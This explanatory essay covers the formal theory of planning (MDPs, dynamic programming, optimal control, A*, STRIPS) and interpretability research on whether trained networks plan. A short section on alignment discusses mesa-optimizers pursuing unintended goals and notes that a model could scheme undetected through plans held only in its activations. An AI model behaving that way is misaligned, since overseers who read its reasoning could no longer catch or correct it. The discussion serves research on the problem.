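# How far search, Markov decision processes and optimal control formalize planning in learned agents

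## What counts as planning

Planning is choosing actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible courses of action. A chess player plans when she works out her opponent's replies before moving, and a route-finding program plans when it compares routes before choosing one. The mathematics of planning is among the oldest in artificial intelligence. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to solve decision problems with many steps, and engineers, computer scientists and statisticians have since added theories of search, control and decisions under hidden information. Someone who writes a planning program today can usually state exactly what problem it solves, and can often prove that its answer is the best one.

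It is hard to tell whether a neural network plans when nobody programmed it to, because training adjusts the network's many numerical weights until its outputs score well and leaves no description of the method. For example, a language model finishing a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" could settle on "rabbit" before it starts the second line and write towards that word, or it could write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme first. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied their own criteria to a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that it improvises. A few months later Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23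 models and called implicit planning universal, even in models with only a billion weights. The disagreement is partly about the networks and partly about what the word "planning" means.

### States, actions and a corridor

Most theories of planning start from the Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent (a program, a robot, an animal, anything that chooses) finds itself in a state, takes an action, lands in a new state and collects a numerical reward on the way. Formally an MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

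- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

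A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value function of a policy gives the total future reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy: V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the expected value, r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict what follows from an action. It may be an exact copy of P and R, or a rough approximation the agent learned.

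A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, illustrates all of this. The agent can move left or right. Moves always succeed, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives no reward, and γ is 0.9. Under the policy "always go right", cell 4 has a value of 1 because the next move earns the reward. Cell 3 has a value of 0.9, cell 2 of 0.81 and cell 1 of 0.729. Under "always go left", every cell has a value of 0, and if the agent chooses its direction by coin toss at each step, cell 4 has a value of about 0.71. A state's value therefore depends on the policy. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, is the standard tool for finding the best policy. The tuple determines which policies are best but not how an agent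 arrives at one, and most arguments about planning concern how it does so.

### What different fields require

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, normally say an agent plans at decision time if it uses an explicit world model to select the actions with the best predicted long-term results. The paper's example is MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and searches that model with Monte Carlo tree search before each move. The field also uses the term "background planning" for computation with a model during training that improves the policy. An agent that worked out beforehand how to get through the corridor, and now only follows the result, is a product of background planning but does not plan as it walks.

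Cognitive scientists can't look inside a person's head for an explicit model, so they emphasize simulation. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, defines planning as deciding by mentally simulating the future consequences of potential courses of action and selecting the one that maximizes expected value. Finding that maximum is demanding because K options at each of N steps give K to the power N sequences, or 59,049 for three options and ten steps. The review describes people who drop unpromising branches or look only a few steps ahead, so the definition, read literally, would exclude much human planning. Presumably it means selecting the best of the courses the person considered.

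Bush and colleagues needed a different definition because they were studying an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which means training a policy by reward without giving the agent a world model or a planning procedure. The explicit-model definition would rule out planning in such an agent without any examination of its internals. They set three conditions: the agent forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. How the agent makes its predictions doesn't matter. This definition keeps the core of the older ones, and an experiment could test whether an agent meets it.

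It still leaves open how many plans there must be. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions and reserve "search" for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could hold a single plan and keep repairing it without comparing it with another. That might satisfy Bush and colleagues if the repairs respond to predicted consequences, but it would not be search. The two groups examined the same type of network on the same puzzle game, and one described a process resembling search while the other doubted, with low confidence, that the network searched at all. A weaker term, look-ahead, covers a network that represents future moves along at least one line, whether or not it compares that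 line with others.

### Could a feedforward network plan?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power over people. The argument concerns systems with what Carlsmith calls agentic planning, meaning that they use a model of the world to make plans that serve their objectives, and then carry them out. His standard is deliberately loose. People may not run anything like a formal planning algorithm, but they do something close enough that we can predict their behavior as if they did, and he requires only the same of a machine. MuZero meets this standard and a thermostat doesn't, while Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, meets it.

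In December 2021 Carlsmith published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which included a review by Ben Garfinkel, and the two then argued about planning. Carlsmith had suggested that a feedforward network with fixed weights, which passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers with no loops, could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip. Garfinkel asked him to compare two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One runs Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates the consequences of different moves to decide which one to play. The other has only the network, whose weights map each position to a move. Garfinkel granted that with enough training the second might play as well as a person, but he thought the underlying cognition would be different.

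He took the ability to benefit from extra thinking time as the sign of planning. A chess player can think longer about a position and find a better move without learning anything new about chess. AlphaGo with search can do the same if someone raises one parameter, but the network alone has no such parameter. He allowed that, under a looser definition of planning, a single pass through a network might contain something equivalent to a search. But the number of layers limits the number of sequential steps, and he thought eight layers were far too few. One participant answered that search yields much of its benefit after relatively few simulated positions, so the required depth might be modest. Another suspected that in a large enough network, trained for long enough, a circuit that simulates moves would be the simplest way to score well.

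Carlsmith replied that he had the looser idea in mind, that something like simulation happens and the output depends on it in the right way. He took Garfinkel to require also that the simulation improve the agent's policy, so that an agent shown the same position twice could do better the second time because of its earlier thinking. This differs slightly from the test Garfinkel had proposed. A program that searches, moves and then discards its search tree passes Garfinkel's test, because it chooses better when it has longer to think. It fails the test Carlsmith attributed to him, because it starts from nothing when the same position comes back. A feedforward network with fixed weights fails both tests but could still plan in Carlsmith's loose sense. Whether any such network does so depends on its internal computation, about which neither man had evidence.

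### Problem, procedure and mechanism

Much of the confusion clears up if we separate the problem (what counts as a right answer), the procedure (the steps that compute that answer), and the mechanism (what a network's weights and activations do). Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

Two agents in the corridor can have the same policy, and so solve the problem equally well, even though only one of them plans while it acts. The first agent looks up its move in a table that lists "right" for each of cells 1 to 4. The second has no table, but uses a world model to simulate both moves before it takes one. In cell 3, it finds that going right brings the reward on the second move, worth 0.9, while going left and then returning by the quickest route brings it on the fourth move, worth 0.9³, or 0.729. It therefore goes right, and the same kind of calculation leads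 it to go right in every other cell.

If the reward moves to cell 1, the second agent turns round once its world model includes the change, but the first keeps walking right until somebody rewrites the table. Such tests are useful, but they don't settle whether an agent is planning, because a bigger table could list the correct move for both reward positions, and the two agents would then behave alike again.

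Psychologists have run into the same difficulty with people. In their best-known experiment, the two-step task, a participant makes two choices in a row. The first usually leads to one set of options but occasionally to another, and the second may pay money. A participant who uses a model of the task can take into account whether a payment followed a common or a rare transition, while one who merely repeats rewarded choices does not. This difference was supposed to distinguish planning from habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues report the objections that sophisticated model-free learning can produce the pattern expected of planners and that planning with mistaken beliefs about the task can look like habit.

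Knowing which procedure a network follows does not tell us how the network implements it. A network that compares going left with going right might compute the two estimates in parallel in one layer, compute them one after the other, or keep a separate marker for each cell on the intended path. An MDP does not specify which mechanism the network uses, so finding out requires examining the network's internals.

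### Probes and patching

The most common way to look for a plan inside a network is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran language models on the first lines of 1,000 rhyming couplets and recorded the activations, a vector h, at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then fitted a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each word in the vocabulary, predicted the rhyme word the model went on to write. They checked the fit on 200 new couplets. The probe is deliberately simple because a more flexible classifier might learn to work out the answer itself. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training a second probe on the raw game board, which shows how much can be predicted without the network's activations.

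A successful probe shows that a model contains information about its future outputs, but that isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though counting by twos requires no plan. The same applies to the corridor. Any network that implements the table must represent which cell the agent is in, and a probe on that representation can learn to report how many moves remain before the reward. From cell 2 the number is always three, so the probe can infer it from the current cell even though the agent never looks ahead.

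Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information with activation patching, in which they replace some activations with those from another run and see whether the output changes. Ma and Rui gave models a first line ending in one rhyme, replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme, and let the models continue. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the most effective layer switched 63% of the continuations to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, although probes could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line instead of the rhyme information at the line break. A related method, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations instead of swapping them.

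Patching has a limit too. Suppose the corridor agent has the bigger table, with entries for a reward at either end. If we copy the activations that encode "reward on the left" into a run where the reward is on the right, the agent will turn left. The representation causes the turn, but the agent is still only looking up an answer. Interventions can show that a plan influences action, but we need different evidence to show that the network evaluated the plan by its predicted consequences. This is the hardest of the three conditions to test.

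### Why alignment researchers ask

What counts as planning matters particularly to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Because this definition concerns internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights, and it might find weights that implement another search. The paper calls this mesa-optimization.

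"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises the concern that a learned search may serve a different objective from the one used in training. In one example, an agent is trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek either doors or red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that seeks red things will competently find its way to the wrong place. An agent that searches can work out a new route to a goal that nobody gave it, whereas one that has only habits might get lost in the new maze.

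Developers watch for misbehaviour in a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but they would miss a plan that exists only in its activations. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to study such planning, since a model might scheme undetected.

It is less clear how much search in particular matters. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledged in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

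## Dynamic programming and optimal control, from the 1950s

The mathematician Richard Bellman began to study decisions with many steps in the summer of 1949, as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force. In recollections reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman wrote that he was interested in planning but thought "planning" was "not a good word for various reasons", so he called his subject dynamic programming.

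To solve such a problem, Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, looked for a policy, which is a rule that gives the decision for each state. The more obvious method is to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the return from each and pick the best. Bellman objected that this yields far more information than anyone needs, because someone who knows what to do in whatever state comes up never has to know the later decisions in advance. A fixed sequence is also unsuitable where chance affects the outcome, because it takes no account of which state the system actually reaches. This is an odd start for a theory of planning, since a policy is not a plan if a plan is a sequence of future actions, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it.

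### The Bellman equation

Bellman's principle of optimality is that, in an optimal policy, whatever the first state and first decision, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that the first decision leads to. If the best route from cell 1 of the corridor passes through cell 3, the rest of that route must be the best route from cell 3, because otherwise a better ending would improve the whole route. The principle fails when the reward depends on something the state leaves out. Suppose cell 5 gave a reward only to agents that had visited cell 1. The best move in cell 3 would then depend on whether the agent had visited cell 1, so the state would have to include that information.

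For a Markov decision process the principle gives an equation for the optimal value function V*:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth whatever its best action is worth, and an action is worth its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For a fixed policy the Bellman equation is the same except that an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. There is one equation for each state. With a fixed policy they are linear, and for the coin-tossing agent in the corridor they give values of about 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71 for cells 1 to 4. The maximum makes the optimal version nonlinear, but it still has exactly one solution if the MDP is finite, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement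 learning, explains.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure. It starts from any guess, such as 0 everywhere, and recomputes the value of every state by putting the current guesses into the right-hand side. One pass over all the states is a sweep. The corridor takes four:

| After sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
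| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only cell 4 changes in the first sweep, because it is the only cell where the next move can earn the reward. In the second sweep, going right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 1 and going left is worth nothing, so cell 3 gets 0.9. The value spreads leftwards one cell per sweep, and a fifth sweep changes nothing. The agent could act well slightly earlier, because after three sweeps the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimate, already goes right in every cell, although cell 1 still has a value of 0.

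Each sweep here uses only numbers from the sweep before. A program could instead overwrite a single table as it goes and, working from right to left, finish the corridor in one sweep. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, note that this asynchronous version also converges, whatever the order of updates, as long as the program keeps updating every state.

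The values converge because of the discount factor γ. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most ε in any state. Their estimates for any action then differ by at most γε, since each estimate averages the values of the next states and multiplies the average by γ. Picking the best action can't widen this gap, because the largest estimates also differ by at most γε. Now let one table hold the true optimal values, which a sweep leaves unchanged. The other table's greatest error shrinks by at least a factor of γ with every sweep, so after k sweeps it is at most γᵏ times its initial size. In the corridor, the greatest error starts at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, matching the bound, before it drops to 0. The bound guarantees that an error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 sweeps if γ is 0.9 and after 459 if γ is 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards needs more computation.

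Policy iteration improves a policy instead of a table of values. It computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Starting from the coin-tossing policy, it needs one improvement, because the values 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71 already rise to the right. Starting from "always go left", where every value is 0, it needs four, because each improvement changes the action in one more cell from left to right. It must stop because every change makes the policy better and there are only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state (16 in the corridor).

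Bellman saw early on that approximating the policy directly could be useful. One of his examples has two gold mines and a single delicate machine. In mine A, which holds an amount x of gold, the machine extracts a fraction r of it with probability p and otherwise breaks for good. In mine B, the amount is y, the fraction s and the probability q. The best policy is to use the machine in A whenever prx/(1 − p) is greater than qsy/(1 − q). Suppose A holds 100 kilograms and the machine survives there with probability 0.8, while B holds 300 and the machine survives with probability 0.5, and it extracts half the gold in either. The next dig would yield an average of 40 kilograms from A and 75 from B, but the two ratios are 200 and 150, so the miner should dig in A, where the machine is more likely to survive. A miner who uses this formula makes the best long-term decision without considering anything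 beyond the next dig. Bellman cautioned readers not to expect such a simple rule in general, since Karlin and Shapiro had found slightly more complicated problems in which this one fails.

### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a factory machine with k possible sources of failure. Its state is a list of k numbers, one for each source, counting the items made since that source was last inspected. At each stage the owner can keep producing, inspect a source or replace a part. Bellman proved that as the production run gets longer, the best choices settle into one fixed policy, provided that any state can follow any other with some minimum probability. Computing that policy gets harder as the number of sources grows. If each number can take 100 values, a machine with two sources of failure has 10,000 states and a machine with ten has 10²⁰.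 Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* say that a sweep takes about S²A operations for S states and A actions, and explain why no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when the MDP is given as tables. In their example, the agent earns a reward of 1 forever in a third of the states and nothing forever in another third. In each remaining state, one action leads to the good states and all the others lead to the bad ones. To find that action, an algorithm must search the table of transition probabilities for the one nonzero entry that leads to a good state, and across all the remaining states there are on the order of S²A entries to search. If the table listed running totals of the probabilities instead, the algorithm could find the entry faster by binary search.

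For problems with continuous states, even an approximate answer can require computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) proved this for the general class of problems by establishing tight lower bounds on the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. Rust's *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* then proved that a randomized algorithm avoids the exponential growth for one subclass. The algorithm computes values for a random sample of states and infers the rest from them. This looked like an important exception for 25 years, until *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) showed that the subclass is small. All but a vanishing fraction of its state variables must behave almost like independent uniform random numbers, which leaves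 little to plan for.

These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast methods for problems with helpful structure. Some structure doesn't help. For example, planning is still provably very hard in factored MDPs, which describe the transitions compactly, one variable at a time. The most useful structure comes from control engineering.

### Control in continuous time

Engineers who steer rockets or motors have to choose a control at every instant. They usually minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, which changes only the sign. Let x be the state and u the control, and let dx/dt = g(x, u) describe how the state moves. The cost per unit of time is c(x, u), and V(x, T) is the lowest total cost attainable from x with time T remaining. The principle of optimality, for a short interval h, gives

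V(x, T + h) ≈ min over u of [c(x, u)h + V(x + g(x, u)h, T)].

Subtract V(x, T) from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink to zero, and the result is

∂V/∂T = min over u of [c(x, u) + g(x, u) ∂V/∂x].

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and Bellman had derived a version of it by 1954. The last term is the rate at which the control changes the future cost, so the best control balances its immediate cost against its effect on future cost.

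In a small example that can be solved by hand, dx/dt = u, so the control u is the velocity, the cost per unit time is x² + u², and the process runs forever. V then doesn't depend on the time remaining, so the left-hand side is 0. The expression x² + u² + uV′(x) is smallest at u = −V′(x)/2, and substituting this gives V′(x) = 2x. The lowest cost from x is therefore x², and the best policy is u = −x, moving towards zero at a speed equal to the distance from it.

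Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in Moscow found a different condition in the 1950s. Their maximum principle follows a single trajectory and adds a second variable, the costate λ, which measures how much a small change in the state at that moment would change the remaining cost. If H = c(x, u) + λg(x, u), then along an optimal trajectory λ satisfies dλ/dt = −∂H/∂x, and u minimizes H at every moment. Pontryagin used the opposite sign, so his version maximizes H, which is why it is called the maximum principle. In the example, H is x² + u² + λu, so u = −λ/2 and dλ/dt = −2x. The optimal trajectory from x₀ is therefore x₀e⁻ᵗ, with the control −x₀e⁻ᵗ.

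The two answers describe the same motion but respond differently to disturbances. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the system a distance d off course. The policy u = −x responds to the new position and brings the system back to zero. The control −x₀e⁻ᵗ depends only on time, so the system stays a distance d from its planned path unless someone solves the problem again from the new state. The advantage of Pontryagin's condition is that it takes less computation. A spacecraft with 12 state variables requires the solution of 24 ordinary differential equations, whereas a table of values with ten points per variable would have 10¹² entries. However, the condition is only a necessary one, so a trajectory can satisfy it without being the best, just as a curve can be flat somewhere other than its lowest point.

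Bellman took years to connect dynamic programming with control. In the passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman says that he had developed the theory for random processes but kept working on control problems with older methods, which failed whenever he changed a small detail. He eventually realized that the solution he wanted was a policy, and that a policy was the mathematical form of what engineers called feedback control.

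### A controller that is one multiplication

The best-known case in which dynamic programming yields a formula has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. In a simple discrete-time example, state x and control u give the next state x + u, each step costs x² + u², and the aim is to minimize the total cost. *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (McCausland, 1972) solves this problem.

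Suppose that the lowest cost with some number of steps to go is Kx². With one more step to go, the agent must minimize x² + u² + K(x + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −[K/(1 + K)] x,

and putting this back in gives a cost of K′x², where

K′ = 1 + K/(1 + K).

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. The single coefficient K determines the value function for every real number x. If the system has to end at zero, K starts at 2 and continues 5/3, 13/8, 34/21, all ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, leave the end state free, and K rises through 1, 3/2, 8/5 and 21/13. Both sequences approach the golden ratio, about 1.618, which is the positive solution of K² = K + 1. The feedback gain K/(1 + K) approaches the reciprocal of the golden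 ratio, about 0.618.

The optimal policy for an unlimited number of steps is therefore u = −0.618x. From x = 10, the controller moves the system to 3.82, then to 1.46, and so on, at a total cost of about 162. Jumping straight to zero would cost 200. With n state variables, K becomes an n-by-n matrix. Linear-quadratic control therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality, because a problem with 12 variables needs a 12-by-12 matrix instead of a grid.

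All the planning happened before the controller was switched on. While it runs, it only multiplies the state x by a fixed number. It has no model of how u affects x and considers no alternatives, yet no planner could do better on this problem. It is also impossible to tell from the gain of 0.618 alone how it was found. An engineer who knew nothing about the dynamics could try gains of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, measure total costs of 1.667, 1.619 and 1.637 from a start at x = 1, and settle near 0.6. Model-free reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error in much the same way.

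### Replanning at every step

Most systems aren't linear, and most have limits that the formula ignores, such as a motor's maximum force. Model predictive control handles such systems by planning while they run. At each step, the controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon from the present state. It carries out only the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. Each plan covers a single trajectory, as Pontryagin's solution does, but replanning at every step lets the controller respond to disturbances such as a gust of wind.

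The length of the horizon matters, and so does what the planner assumes about its end. McCausland's formulas give the first move for any horizon, so they also give the gain of a controller that replans at every step:

| Steps in the horizon | Gain if the plan must end at zero | Gain if the end is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.615 |

A controller that looks one step ahead, with no constraint on where it ends, never moves, because moving has an immediate cost and the benefit comes after its horizon. If it is required to end at zero, it jumps there in one move, at a total cost about 24% above the optimum. With a four-step horizon, both versions have gains within half a percent of the optimal one. An observer who saw only the moves would have trouble distinguishing either version, which solves a planning problem at every step, from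 a controller that just multiplies the state by a fixed gain.

If each push starts to have half its former effect, the best gain rises to about 0.78. A predictive controller with a long enough horizon adopts that gain as soon as someone corrects its model, while the fixed controller stays at 0.618.

### What survives approximation

Solving an optimization problem at every step can be too slow to control a fast machine. An alternative is to run the planner offline on many states, record its choices and train a neural network to reproduce them. This is called amortized planning. The planning computation is done for training, and the finished network then reproduces the planner's answers without running it. In the linear example, the training data would be pairs such as the state 10 and the choice −6.18, and a network with a single weight could fit them perfectly.

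In earlier work, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a network to predict the fewest moves needed to solve puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement. They first trained it on correct answers, and later without any, by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. They present most of deep reinforcement learning as dynamic programming with three approximations. The program updates only the states it visits, uses one sampled outcome instead of an average over all of them, and replaces the table of values with a network. In their new experiments, they trained policies by trial and error, and these generalized to unseen puzzles almost as well as policies from exact combinatorial methods. Training can produce a good policy for Blocksworld, but a policy that has to decide quickly probably can't solve every puzzle in the fewest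 moves, because finding the shortest solution is computationally intractable.

*Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* proves that if no state's value is off by more than ε, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. This bound is 18 times ε when γ is 0.9 and 198 times ε when γ is 0.99. In the corridor, if a network overestimates cell 1 by 0.05, at 0.779, and underestimates cell 2 by 0.05, at 0.76, the agent in cell 1 prefers to go left, where it bumps into the wall forever. It loses the full 0.729 that the cell was worth, which is close to the bound of 0.9. If every error were below 0.04, the agent would choose correctly everywhere and lose nothing. The guarantee depends on the worst error in any state, but developers can usually measure a network's error only in the states they have sampled.

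Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* that each policy update is guaranteed to bring an improvement when learning uses a table, but that such guarantees are hard to establish with a network. They conclude that learning alone can't make a robot safe enough to care for a frail person. In their design, which they tested in a simulated home, a symbolic planner chooses the tasks and a predictive controller with a physical model moves the robot, while learning adjusts both. The design relies on the physical model, and any guarantee derived from that model holds only as far as the model is right. Their scenario includes a gyroscopic effect that the engineers haven't fully characterized and the robot has to learn.

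Other agents learn the whole model, such as TD-MPC2, which Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) use in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. TD-MPC2 compresses the state into a list of numbers, predicts the next list for each candidate action, and ranks the candidates by predicted reward plus discounted value. This is model predictive control with learned parts. The agent also has a policy network, trained without the model, that suggests starting candidates to the planner and could act without it.

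Such an agent's predictions go wrong when the environment changes, for example when a walking robot's motors lose strength. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil trained a second network to correct the world model from a few seconds of experience, gathered with random actions. In their locomotion and manipulation tasks, this worked better than retraining the model by gradient descent or giving it the recent experience as extra input. The experiments covered new environments only from the families used in training, so it remains untested on entirely new kinds of change.

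### One policy, several computations

Exact values make planning almost unnecessary. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that an agent with V* needs to look only one step ahead, because V* already accounts for everything that can happen later. An agent that stores a value for each action in each state, usually written Q*, doesn't need to look ahead at all. In each cell of the corridor, it only compares two stored numbers.

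Dynamic programming defines the optimal policy exactly and supplies procedures for finding it, but the definition fits these agents as well as it fits the earlier ones that simulated their moves or looked them up. The agent with stored action values is a particularly awkward case for anyone examining a trained network. A probe would find a correct estimate of each move's long-term result, and patching would confirm that the larger estimate determines the agent's move, even though the agent never predicts a future state.

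## Heuristic search and symbolic planning, from the 1950s

Dynamic programming computes a value for every state, which is wasteful if an agent needs only one route from one starting point. Search starts at the current state and examines others only until it finds a route to the goal. An early example is the General Problem Solver (GPS), written by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it a few years after Bellman's first papers.

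GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an operator (an action or a rule) that reduces it. If the operator can't be applied yet, GPS sets a subgoal of making it applicable and works on that in the same way. The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the program proving a theorem in logic. Near the end, the current expression is "(P or Q) and R" and the goal is "(Q or P) and R". GPS finds that the left-hand parts differ and completes the proof by applying a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or". Earlier, it rejects a subgoal that is no easier than one it is already working on, which helps keep it from looping.

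Reducing differences is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't guarantee a solution. Someone in a courtyard whose only gate faces away from their destination has to get farther from the destination before they can get closer.

### A* and the price of a wrong estimate

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, worked with a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions with costs. Mathematicians already had algorithms that always found the cheapest path but took little interest in how long they ran. Programmers had tricks that sped up the search in particular problems but could miss the best path. The new algorithm, A*, combined the two by giving each node n a score:

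f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path to n found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic, a quickly computed estimate of the remaining cost. On a road map, h could be the straight-line distance to the destination. A* keeps a list of open nodes, which it has reached but not yet expanded. It repeatedly takes the open node with the lowest f, stops if that node is a goal, and otherwise expands it by generating its successors and scoring them. If it later finds a lower-cost path to a node, it updates that node's score.

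In an example graph with four nodes, the edges from the start S to A and B have lengths 1 and 2. The edge from A to the goal G has length 5 and the edge from B to G has length 2, so the shortest path goes through B and has length 4. The heuristic estimates of the remaining distance are h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 2. After expanding S, A* has f(A) = 1 + 4 = 5 and f(B) = 2 + 2 = 4. It expands B, finds G at a distance of 4, and stops because no open node has a lower score. It never expands A, because even an optimistic estimate puts every path through A at 5 or more.

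A* always finds a shortest path if h never overestimates, a property known as admissibility. To see why, let C be the length of the shortest path and suppose that A* is about to stop with a longer one. The shortest path must contain an open node n that A* has already reached by the best route. So g(n) is exact, h(n) is at most the true remaining distance, and f(n) is at most C. But A* takes the lowest score first, so it would have expanded n before accepting the longer path. The proof also requires every edge length to be at least some fixed positive amount, or the search might never end.

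If h(B) is raised to 7 while the true remaining cost is still 2, the score of B becomes 9. A* then expands A first, finds G at a cost of 6 and stops. That cost is 50% higher than necessary, and nothing in the run shows the error.

A learned heuristic carries this risk because a neural network trained to estimate remaining costs will guess too high in some states and too low in others. Ståhlberg and colleagues mention a program for Rubik's Cube that guides its search with such a network. Underestimates only slow A* down, by making it expand nodes it could have skipped, but overestimates can make it return a worse path. The proof also shows that if h never overestimates by more than ε, the path costs at most C + ε. In the example, any h(B) below 4 still gives the right answer. A greedy policy is less protected from such errors, as the agent stuck against the corridor wall showed.

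A heuristic that overestimates can miss the cheapest path, but it is sometimes worth using. For road maps, Hart and colleagues suggested estimating the remaining distance by adding the east-west and north-south distances to the destination. Because roads are rarely straight, this usually still finds the shortest route, often with less work. A heuristic h is consistent if h(m) is never more than the cost of getting from m to n plus h(n). Hart and colleagues also proved that, apart from ties, no algorithm that has the same information and guarantees the cheapest path can expand fewer nodes than A* with a consistent heuristic. This result counts only expansions, and an elaborate heuristic may take more time to compute than it saves.

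### Describing the world in facts

Nobody can draw the whole graph for a robot that moves boxes around a building. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planner that generates the graph as it searches, from a list of facts, a set of operators and a goal. Each operator has a precondition and two lists of effects. The operator push(k, m, n), which moves object k from place m to place n, looks like this:

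- Precondition: the robot is at m and k is at m.
- Delete: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add: the robot is at n; k is at n.

Suppose the robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c, and the goal is to have both boxes at a. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the present facts and treats the unfinished proof as the difference to reduce, as GPS would. Pushing B from b to a would supply one missing fact. This push requires the robot to be at b, which goto(a, b) achieves, and that action can be applied immediately. Handling C the same way gives a four-step plan: goto(a, b), push(B, b, a), goto(a, c), push(C, c, a).

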